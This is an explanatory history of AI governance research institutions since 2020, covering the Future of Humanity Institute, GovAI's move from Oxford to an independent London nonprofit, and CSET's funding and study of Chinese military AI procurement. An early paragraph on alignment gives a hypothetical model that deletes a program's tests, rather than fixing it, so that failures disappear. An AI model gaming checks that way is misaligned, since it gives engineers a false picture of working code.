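# The growth of AI governance research institutions since 2020

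## What is AI governance research, and who was doing it in 2020?

AI governance means the norms, laws, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers the study of these things, which draws on political science, law, economics, philosophy and computer science. In 2020 the field was small, with a centre at Oxford, a more practical one in Washington, some staff at AI companies, and researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere who spent part of their time on it. Many of these people knew each other, and a fair number were affiliated with two of these places.

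AI governance researchers ask, for example, who should be told before a company releases a model that its own tests suggest could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The company might tell a government agency, the makers of the vulnerable software, or rival companies whose next models will have the same ability. If it should tell an agency, researchers must also consider which one, how many weeks ahead, and whether the agency can forbid the release. They also ask what happens to a company that keeps quiet. Answering these questions takes knowledge of law, regulators and what companies gain by hiding bad news, plus enough computer science to know how far to trust the tests.

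Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, an engineer might tell a model to make a faulty program pass its tests. The model could repair the program or delete the tests, and the engineer would see no more failures either way. Alignment researchers look for ways to train a model to repair the program, even when nobody checks.

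Technical AI safety is the wider term and covers all research on AI systems themselves that aims to prevent harm. It includes alignment, interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it gave a particular answer) and robustness (getting a system to behave well when its inputs are strange or hostile). A robustness researcher testing the hospital-hacking model might reword a forbidden request several hundred times to see whether the model complies with any version.

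Solving alignment completely would not settle the question about disclosure, because a model that does exactly what its user intends would also do what a burglar intends. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's survival, reached a similar view in the 2010s. Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that he and his colleagues came to see the safe development and deployment of AI as a separate set of problems, which might remain even if someone solved the technical problem of safety.

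Governance researchers do need technical answers, though. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Oxford centre, asked in an early set of slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, how much more it costs to build a safe advanced system than an unsafe one. His guesses ran from an extra 10 per cent of development costs to an extra 1,000 per cent, with "near impossible" beyond that. He also asked whether engineers could do the safety work alongside everything else or only at the end, and whether anyone could demonstrate that a finished system was safe. Companies might pay an extra 10 per cent without being forced, but at 1,000 per cent a company that pays loses to one that doesn't, so only a rule that binds both will help. If nobody can demonstrate safety, an inspector can't tell whether a company has followed that rule.

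People in the field have never fully agreed on its scope. Dafoe's slides limit it to global norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* includes any local or global norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. Muehlhauser's definition therefore covers a city's rules on face recognition, while Dafoe's does not. In the comments on Dafoe's September 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, which made the case for the field, one reader guessed that AI governance meant "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk". Another commenter called that basically their favourite definition, but admitted that defining the field by what it excludes is not very satisfying.

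The first reader also objected more sharply to putting people who plan for a superintelligence project on the scale of the Manhattan Project in the same field as people who worry about ordinary AI and inequality. The reply was that the two groups share some expertise, that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, and that specialists could split off later. The reader was not persuaded that the expertise overlapped much.

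### Research, advice, advocacy and lobbying

"AI policy", as newspapers tend to use the term, covers at least four activities by people who talk to officials about AI. The differences between these activities matter for judging what those people produce.

AI governance research investigates questions such as whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, both at GovAI (the Oxford centre), examined this question in 2020. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours the defence. They argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research, and offered a framework for judging which side publication would favour.

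Policy advisers start with a decision that an official has to make. Members of the US Congress asked experts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington about provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Advisers in that position have to answer legislators' questions on the legislators' timetable. GovAI similarly responded to the European Commission's public consultation on its AI strategy in 2020.

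Advocates start with a position and try to get it adopted. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, and its members write, meet diplomats and hold events to get one. They may draw on excellent research, but they are not waiting for its results to decide what to support.

When a company lobbies, its employees or hired consultants advocate to officials for rules that the company can accept or profit from. These rules may well be good policy, but the company asks for them only if they serve its interests.

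The same person can do several of these in a week. Muehlhauser distinguished only between research and what he called "practice and influence", which meant getting companies and governments to act on good ideas, and his employer funded both. GovAI's reply to the Commission contained both analysis and recommendations. A fair test of whether such a document is research is whether its writers could have published the opposite conclusion and kept their jobs.

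### The field in 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its shift to AI was unplanned. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about risks to human existence, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI then attracted more funding, and just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. Its governance group became its largest team.

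By then relations with the university had soured. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Sandberg reports that staff once had to read and write 308 emails to receive a small grant that both the donor and the university had already approved. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg worked at FHI and says his history of it is not unbiased.

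GovAI grew out of Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016, and an Oxford programme that followed in 2017. GovAI dates its founding to 2018, the year Dafoe published a research agenda for the field, and it remained part of FHI until 2021.

In 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. They published two major reports and 15 academic papers on widely varying subjects, and at least one paper, on women's suffrage and peace between democracies, was not about AI. Cullen O'Keefe studied how national security had influenced past American antitrust decisions. O'Keefe, Dafoe and four others proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI developer would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy. The piece with the most immediate readership was probably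 a guide to writing the statement of possible effects on society that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had begun to require with every submission. GovAI researchers wrote the guide with colleagues elsewhere, and its page drew over 14,000 views, compared with roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference.

CSET belongs to Georgetown University's school of foreign service, and its staff write for national security officials. It had two employees in December 2018 and launched publicly in February 2019 with a founding grant of $55 million. By May 2020 its staff had given 200 briefings to policymakers, and by September they had published 50 pieces of analysis. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its executive director describes it as Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology, and says it quickly became the largest research organisation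 in the world working on AI policy. That is CSET's own assessment, but the pace of its work in its first two years makes it easy to believe.

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, had a small policy team. Three of its members, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, on the day in February 2019 when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version because it feared people would misuse the full one, so the team was dealing in practice with the disclosure problem, the question of what a developer should publish and when. Cullen O'Keefe joined the team in August 2019, just after law school. O'Keefe (2020) wrote in an online forum post, *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, that he was also an affiliate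 of GovAI, where he had been an intern.

Ties to more than one institution were common. GovAI's affiliates in 2020 included Brundage at OpenAI; Carrick Flynn, Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot at CSET; and people at DeepMind, Google's AI company. In April 2020 OpenAI researchers led a report on how AI developers could make claims about their own systems that outsiders can check. Three of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers and six were GovAI affiliates. Sharing people can help institutions exchange ideas quickly, but it also makes agreement between them count for less than it seems to.

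Cambridge had two university centres that worked on AI governance among other subjects. FHI's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became founding director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which started in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with FHI as a partner, followed in 2016. CSER's *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020) lists six peer-reviewed papers, one on norms for publishing AI research and the others on subjects such as disaster response, the ethics of human extinction and the decline of the Roman Empire. A Cambridge researcher who commented on Dafoe's essay thought that colleagues at both centres would agree with much of its framing of the risks.

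### Longtermism and Open Philanthropy

FHI, GovAI and CSET shared a funder that became interested in AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future matters a great deal.

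Longtermists focus on AI because they think it is a leading source of existential risk. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, from nuclear war at one in 1,000 and from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. These are his considered judgements, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check them against. Anyone who accepts even the rough proportions will fund work on AI first.

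Open Philanthropy funded this work. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and it dates its support for AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though a large part of the second grant went unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to hire and then stopped hiring. A further $450,000 went to GovAI in May 2020 to bring in two senior researchers and one postdoctoral researcher (Good Ventures, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, 2020).

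Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants, said he did not know which policies to back. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether success would be good or bad. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so it yields 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

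A funder in that position has reason to pay for people and research on basic questions before it pays for campaigns, and much of the money did go to research at GovAI, to scholarships and career advice, and to CSET for informing governments. The recipients were not necessarily longtermists. Muehlhauser wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus, and that he would fund useful work whatever its motive.

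### Other roots

Many people studying AI governance in 2020 had none of this background. Data & Society in New York, Upturn in Washington and the AI Now Institute at New York University grew out of civil rights work, sociology and the study of labour. They typically asked about systems already in use, such as whether a job applicant rejected by software can find out why, and to whom she can appeal. They were also more inclined to treat the power of large technology companies as the problem itself, whereas a longtermist might worry mainly that something dangerous could be built there.

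The two communities overlapped more in their subjects than in their members. Dafoe's early slides list fairness in hiring, lending and policing among the near-term challenges, and GovAI's later work covered privacy and inequality. In December 2020 GovAI helped to organise a NeurIPS workshop on the broader effects of AI research, where people from both communities spoke, including Jake Metcalf of Data & Society, Logan Koepke of Upturn, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI.

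## How did GovAI leave Oxford, and what did it become?

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 because its director took a job at an AI company. It restarted as a small nonprofit in the same city and operated under another charity's legal status until 2024, then set up its own legal entities. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff and a London office, and it was spending three times as much as two years earlier.

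### Leaving the university

In 2021 Allan Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. Oxford told GovAI that he could not also hold a university appointment, and that GovAI needed him to have one to remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI gave this account in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dafoe took the job, and GovAI became an independent nonprofit.

GovAI's leaders had thought about setting up a nonprofit before the DeepMind job came up. They expected much less administration outside the university and more freedom to try new activities, which must have been important to them after the previous year's freeze at FHI. They also pointed out that most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so the Oxford affiliation no longer described the community very well. Because of this earlier thinking, GovAI's staff were ready to leave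 when the DeepMind job prompted the move.

The new organisation launched in October 2021, with Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale research group, as Acting Director. The first announcement had described Dafoe as a future co-leader, which led one reader to ask how a DeepMind employee could help run a centre that studies the regulation of companies like DeepMind. At the relaunch, Dafoe's title was President, and GovAI described his role as advising the organisation and collaborating on research.

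Eight other people made up the first core team. Markus Anderljung ran policy work, Alexis Carlier ran strategy, and Anne le Roux ran operations. Noemi Dreksler designed surveys, Joslyn Barnhart led applied research, Anton Korinek led work on the economics of AI, and Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford worked on strategic modelling. Another 18 people were affiliates, including staff at AI companies and other research groups.

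The move probably changed the team's daily work less than its legal status. The team worked in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow and head of its AI governance team. Anderljung, Carlier and le Roux had spent months working on the move, arranging a new legal home, changing the organisational structure, building a website and helping to raise $3.8 million for the coming years. Garfinkel wrote afterwards that the main benefit was flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes.

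### Independence in two stages

GovAI put off forming its own legal entity by using a fiscal sponsor, which in 2021 was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Under fiscal sponsorship, a project uses an existing charity's legal status to employ people and receive tax-deductible gifts. The charity usually handles the project's donations, contracts and payroll, while the project's leaders direct the work. GovAI called its arrangement temporary.

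The sponsorship lasted until 2024. GovAI's later reports name the sponsor as Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), which also covers the first months of 2024, describes the separation from Effective Ventures as a plan that staff expected to take a lot of their time. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that they completed it during 2024. GovAI therefore calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. Accounts that date its independence to 2021 refer to its exit from Oxford.

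GovAI now consists of a US charity and a British nonprofit company that the charity legally controls, though most people in the field think of GovAI as British. Each entity has its own staff and board.

In 2024 GovAI's advisory board became a formal board of directors, which made its members legally responsible for the organisation. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left the board at that point, while Toby Ord, Helen Toner of CSET and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley stayed. They soon invited two academics to join them: Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the power of states, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding director of CSER. By November 2026 Ord had left too, and Dafoe was one of GovAI's affiliates.

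FHI's closure in April 2024 made little practical difference to GovAI. GovAI's staff had been outside the university for more than two years and got their legal and administrative support from Effective Ventures. A month after the closure, GovAI listed 25 people across research and operations and was planning to hire more. FHI had created GovAI and still employed its director at the relaunch. If GovAI had still been part of FHI when it closed, its researchers would presumably have lost their posts too.

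### Growth in staff and spending

GovAI's staff doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and its yearly spending tripled.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending for the year | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |

The staff figures include people in one-year visiting posts. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a separate count for the research team, which grew from 11 people to 17 during 2025.

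GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, but its research grew by less. Premises and equipment took up about 10 per cent of the budget in 2024, or roughly $600,000. In 2025 they took up about 20 per cent, or roughly $2.4 million, partly because GovAI had to fit out a new office in London. That rise accounts for nearly a third of the total increase in spending.

Staff costs also roughly doubled, from about $3.6 million to $7.1 million, although the number of staff rose by only a third. One reason is that GovAI includes seasonal fellows in staff costs but not in its count of full-time staff. These fellows spend three months on a research project, and GovAI took more than twice as many in 2025 as in 2024. People hired in mid-2024 also drew a full year's pay for the first time in 2025.

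GovAI had left Oxford partly to escape administration. Independence let its managers decide how much administration they needed, but they still had to build a good deal of it themselves. Effective Ventures had handled many of GovAI's operational tasks, and in 2024 GovAI more than doubled its operations team to take them over. In 2025 it set up a personnel team, hired more recruiters and had its first audit, which covered the 2024 accounts. It later added a general counsel.

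By November 2026, GovAI's Team page listed 60 people, excluding affiliates and directors. Judging by their job titles, about 27 were mainly researchers. The others managed research, ran fellowships, recruited, edited, or ran the offices. The page is not a formal headcount, so the total is only roughly comparable with the figure of 40 for the end of 2025, but the organisation had clearly kept growing. At the start of the year, GovAI had said it wanted to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent, which would mean between 21 and 26 people.

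Garfinkel still led GovAI, now as Executive Director. Anderljung had moved from Director of Policy and Research to Principal Researcher. John Halstead, who had arrived as a visiting scholar and received a longer-term post in 2025, was now Director of Research.

### London and Washington

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross, in central London, in April 2025. Its leaders wanted to hire from a larger pool of people and be nearer to officials and other policy organisations. They also needed more space, having expected for at least a year to outgrow the Oxford office. The new office has room for visitors and events, and GovAI wants it to be a meeting place for the whole field.

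In November 2025, GovAI held an event there to look back on the two years since the first international AI safety summit, which Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, and Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, who had helped to found GovAI and later worked at OpenAI. GovAI could have held the event in Oxford, but King's Cross is close enough for a minister to visit between meetings.

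GovAI has taken longer to build a presence in Washington. In its report on 2023, it planned to hire one or two policy researchers there and to consider a permanent team if that went well. In 2024 it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers, and its main contact was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards. In 2025 it hired two visiting scholars to work on US policy, and in October it opened its first fellowship in Washington. At the start of 2026 it said it was establishing an office there for the fellowship and a growing number of long-term researchers.

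GovAI's job adverts from 2026 suggest how large the plan had become. The advert for *Head of US Policy* described an "ambitious buildup in Washington, DC" and offered control of GovAI's research on federal policy. The *DC Chief of Staff* was to build the team, relationships and physical presence that GovAI would need in the city. Applications for that post had closed by November.

GovAI describes its Washington fellowship and its part-time course for US policy staff as bipartisan, a word it does not use for its London programmes. Because it began in a British university with money from longtermist donors, it has good reason to reassure Republicans and Democrats that it favours neither party.

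### How the organisation works

GovAI's permanent researchers, called Research Fellows, have renewable two-year contracts. They choose questions, write papers and memos, advise officials and companies, and supervise newer people. GovAI has no separate staff to take their findings to governments, as a larger think tank might. It tells applicants that researchers do their own policy engagement, so the person who wrote a paper is likely to be the one who explains it to officials.

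Research Scholars come for one year, with a supervisor from GovAI or its wider network and a lot of freedom over how to spend the time. Some write academic papers or do technical research, while others advise policymakers or start their own projects. One scholar's year led to a report on the benefits and risks of releasing powerful models openly. In November 2026 GovAI had 16 scholars and only seven Research Fellows, so its research staff turns over quickly. Of the 11 scholars it welcomed in its report on 2025, only three were still on the staff list that month.

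Lennart Heim's career at GovAI shows how one post can lead to the next. He came on a three-month fellowship with little experience of the subject, became a Research Scholar, and then joined the staff. Within about two years he was one of the best-known specialists on using computing hardware to govern AI. He left to lead a research programme at RAND, a large American think tank. GovAI counts such departures as successes because it wants to supply other institutions with people as well as papers, but it keeps losing researchers at about the time they become most useful to it.

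Some scholars and staff spend part of their time on secondment, working inside another institution while keeping their GovAI post. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has taken several, and in 2024 others went to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Two more worked for the strategic foresight unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and recommends policies. A secondee might spend three days a week helping officials draft a policy and two days writing about it at GovAI. The ministry gets expertise it has trouble hiring, and the researcher learns which proposals a civil servant can use.

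GovAI's internal structure has become more formal as it has grown. It set up a Policy Team under Anderljung in August 2022, then dissolved it in 2024 into workstreams, looser groups of people working on related questions. In 2025, with more researchers to organise, it created two teams. Jonas Freund leads the Risk Management Team, which studies how AI companies should handle dangerous systems. Luca Righetti started the Threat Modelling Team, which estimates how much harm particular AI abilities could cause. Halstead took over that team when Righetti moved to more hands-on work on biological security.

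GovAI also began to help people found organisations. By November 2026 it was advertising a one-year salaried post for an "Entrepreneur-in-Residence", with $150,000 in start-up funding from partner funders. Former participants in its programmes had founded the Safe AI Forum, which arranges international discussions of AI safety, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies.

### From foundational questions to advice on frontier AI

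In 2021 much of GovAI's work would have fitted in a university politics department. Its publications that year included a history of the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945, a study of how states acquire reputations for resolve in a crisis, and several papers on technology and the rise of great powers. It also published a review of the legal tools the US government could use to shape AI. By 2025 every title on GovAI's publication list was about AI, and many were about a particular rule, test or company practice.

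Replying to a question under the announcement that it was leaving Oxford, GovAI described most of its work up to then as "fairly foundational", but said that more of it had offered concrete advice in the previous year or two. It said this was because the field was maturing, governments were starting to regulate AI, and some of its researchers wanted to do more practical work. It added that its policy research had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation.

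GovAI created the Policy Team to move towards giving advice. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, Anderljung (2022) argued that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years. The team planned to spend some time advising and advocating, but expected other organisations to do most of that.

Demand for AI governance research then rose unexpectedly fast. In 2023 Britain held its AI safety summit and founded the institute that now tests AI models, the US president issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union negotiated the last parts of its AI Act. Garfinkel wrote that policymakers had woken up "quite abruptly" to the possibility that AI could transform the world, but that governments and companies were still unsure what to do about it. GovAI sent memos and secondees to the British government and responded to consultations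 in Washington. Between January 2023 and March 2024 its researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 papers, articles and other pieces.

Much of this work concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GovAI's main subjects in 2024 were how to regulate these models, how their developers should manage risk, and how governments could control AI through compute, the computing power it needs. By then, many developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. GovAI's researchers commented on some companies' drafts, and in November 2024 GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on the frameworks for about 100 people.

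In 2025 GovAI described six main workstreams:

- Risk management, on how developers should write their safety frameworks and how outsiders could check that they follow them.
- Threat modelling, on turning the results of tests into estimates of real danger, above all from biological weapons.
- US policy, on exports, data centres and what the government should measure about work.
- The economics of AI, on which tasks and firms the technology affects.
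- Regulatory design, on which developers and models a law should cover and how a regulator should supervise them.
- Agent governance, on AI systems that act for their users, for example by making phone calls or buying things online.

Compute was no longer listed as a separate workstream, although it still came up in the work on regulation. Heim's departure for RAND is probably part of the reason. In a group this size, one person can make a subject prominent, and it may fade when they leave. The economics work, by contrast, grew after GovAI hired Sam Manning in 2023 as its first staff researcher on automation and jobs.

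At its relaunch, GovAI described its purpose as building a global research community to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. By 2025, its stated purpose was to help decision-makers through that transition by providing analysis and trained people. Researchers can still study basic questions under the newer wording, but they need some idea of who will use the answers.

GovAI expected its work to become even more practical in 2026. Its risk management team planned to study how companies could comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, including how to audit those companies. The threat modelling team planned to cover cybercrime, chemical weapons and attacks on the electrical grid. GovAI also wanted to start studying how states use AI, including in their armed forces, and what happens when AI systems automate AI research.

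## How did CSET study AI as a question of national security?

GovAI moved only gradually towards advising governments, but CSET's founders wanted from the start to give Washington's defence, intelligence and trade officials a kind of technical analysis that was hard to find there. Much of CSET's work since then has been about China, including what its army buys, which chips it can make and how it acquires foreign technology.

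### A think tank for security officials

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019), he explained the need for the new centre by describing AI as a topic "where the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply".

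An official deciding whether to restrict sales of a chipmaking machine has to know whether the buyer could get a similar one from another country. The people best able to answer often work for the companies that sell the machines. CSET could study such questions and had no product to sell. Its first topics were competition between countries in science and industry, the movement of skilled people and knowledge, and how AI might combine with other technologies.

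Some people thought a whole organisation for studying AI and national security was excessive. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, recalls in the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that when the founders proposed it, people asked whether they meant about four staff.

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant anyway. *Georgetown University*, its write-up of the grant, explains that staff expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent. They thought such action could help or do harm depending on details nobody could yet foresee, so they wanted officials to have good advice when the demands came. They also thought Matheny was an unusual find, because intelligence and defence officials respected him and he worried more than most of them did about the risks of new technology.

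Open Philanthropy's staff believed that these officials were making a mistake. They agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that technological superiority is not the same as security. If two rival states each rush AI into their missile warning systems, both may be in more danger than before, even with excellent equipment, because either system could raise a false alarm and leave the other side minutes to respond. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make such accidents and arms races more likely, and hoped that CSET would help officials take these risks seriously.

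Open Philanthropy's staff also had doubts about the grant. They worried that experts understood the risks of advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET might provoke regulation too early by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. So much depended on Matheny that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

### Who has paid for it

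Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder from 2019 to 2025. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the two large grants that followed the founding grant.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Founding CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
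| After August 2021 | $3.33 million over three years | Study of risky biological research |

CSET gives a different figure for the last round. It announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The difference probably comes from the biology project, which Open Philanthropy counted separately because it was part of another programme. The last two grants in the table total $42.25 million. All four total $105.25 million, or about $15 million a year over seven years.

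Other foundations gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $3 million over three years from March 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $250,000 for work on how the federal government could use generative AI.

By 2025 CSET had a more varied group of donors. In its annual report for that year, CSET lists two gifts of at least $1 million, from Craig Falls and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and three foundations, including Hewlett, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractors Leidos and Forterra gave smaller sums, and the chipmaker Nvidia and Richard Danzig gave less than $15,000 each.

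The gifts in these bands total at least $2.4 million, with no upper limit. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not on the list. But the list covers only gifts made that year, so CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. With 50 staff, it would almost certainly have needed more than $2.4 million.

### Data, Chinese sources and security experience

Large grants with no fixed list of papers to deliver let CSET hire people who would be expensive for a normal think tank and give them time for research. Its first director of data science, Dewey Murdick, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas, its lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst at the part of the CIA that studies public sources. CSET has continued to hire from the security services. Cara LaPointe, who became director of analysis in autumn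 2025, spent more than two decades in the US Navy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

CSET's data team works with collections of millions of research papers, too many for an analyst to read. Companies appear in them under thousands of name variants. To count Google's papers, for instance, the team has to recognise that "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google. Missing such variants makes a company or country look weaker than it is. Toner told ChinaTalk that the team had used language models to match these names far more accurately than before.

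CSET also publishes tools that anyone can use. Its Map of Science groups research papers by subject so users can see which fields are growing. Its Supply Chain Explorer covers the steps in making advanced chips and the countries that can carry them out.

CSET's China specialists can read laws, speeches and purchase records that most American officials can't. CSET also translates Chinese documents for others to use. Toner sees the translations and the data work as part of a model that larger think tanks, such as RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, have since adopted.

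CSET's researchers then take their findings directly to officials, much as GovAI's do. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET's staff asked officials how they would enforce the limits and whether they had the information to do it. Officials need to know which Chinese companies make military products before they can stop Americans from investing in them.

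### Studying what China's army buys

Data scientists and China specialists at CSET worked together on *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which investigated who sells AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. If the policy succeeds, American sanctions on China's traditional arms makers will miss many of the PLA's suppliers.

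The PLA publishes notices that name the winners of some of its contracts. McFaul and colleagues collected those from January 2023 to December 2024 and used a long list of Chinese terms, such as those for "face recognition" and "swarm", to find notices that might concern AI. They then sorted these notices twice, once by searching the project titles for further keywords and once by giving each notice to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a written definition of what counted as AI. Where the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. This left 2,857 notices.

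The language model also extracted the price, the winner and the rival bidders from each notice, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They then looked up every organisation that had won at least two contracts. Many were subsidiaries, so the researchers credited their contracts to the parent company, which reduced the number of organisations from 439 to 338. They classed companies that reported no state ownership as "nontraditional vendors".

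| Suppliers with at least two contracts | Number | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies still won the most money. One of them, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. But nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these vendors were less than 15 years old. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, had already sold the PLA a complete combat drone, a kind of sale that only state companies used to make.

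Civilian universities in China also won military contracts. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their links to the armed forces, had rated it "low risk". An American university that relied on the rating would not have expected a research partner there to be doing military work.

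Procurement records have serious gaps. They omit secret contracts, which may well include the most important ones. The notices that state a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's reported military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. A notice also shows only that the PLA chose a supplier, not whether the supplier delivered on time or the software worked.

The definition of AI was also broad. It included hardware that "may" use AI, so an order for drones could count even if nobody knew how much the drones could do on their own. The keywords for project titles included "data" and "server", which appear in many ordinary computer purchases. Much therefore depended on the language model's classifications and on the judgement of the people who settled the disagreements.

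Ownership is hard to establish too. iFlytek Digital won more contracts than any other nontraditional vendor. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but its executives were among the new owners. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

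The study also has only two years of data, which is too little to show much change over time or establish whether nontraditional vendors are taking a growing share of the work. Some notices from early 2023 were missing, so the researchers compared May to December in each year, when the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. They call this an increase of 16 per cent, but it is 20 per cent.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether China's military-civil fusion policy caused the pattern they found. The next month, McFaul and Bresnick made a stronger claim in *Foreign Policy*, writing that military-civil fusion was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing—it is a reality". CSET reprints the passage in its annual report. The data support a narrower conclusion, that many companies without declared state owners, and some civilian universities, win small public contracts for military AI.

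CSET's researchers recommended checking individual partners more carefully rather than cutting all American ties with Chinese universities. This would require more research like theirs. They warned that blanket restrictions could damage useful research and isolate American companies and scientists, and Bresnick criticised what he called the "sledgehammer approach".

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a later study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests in which the PLA described what it wanted to buy over the same two years. It found requests for AI in every domain of warfare, including software to help commanders make decisions and to combine information from different sensors.

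### The early work on chips

CSET began studying chips before most officials took much interest in them. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published *AI Chips*, a technical report explaining why advanced AI depends on specialized chips. Developers need enormous amounts of computation, and the best AI chips have very small components and a design suited to the calculations that AI systems repeat most often. Khan and Mann estimated that doing the same work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times as much.

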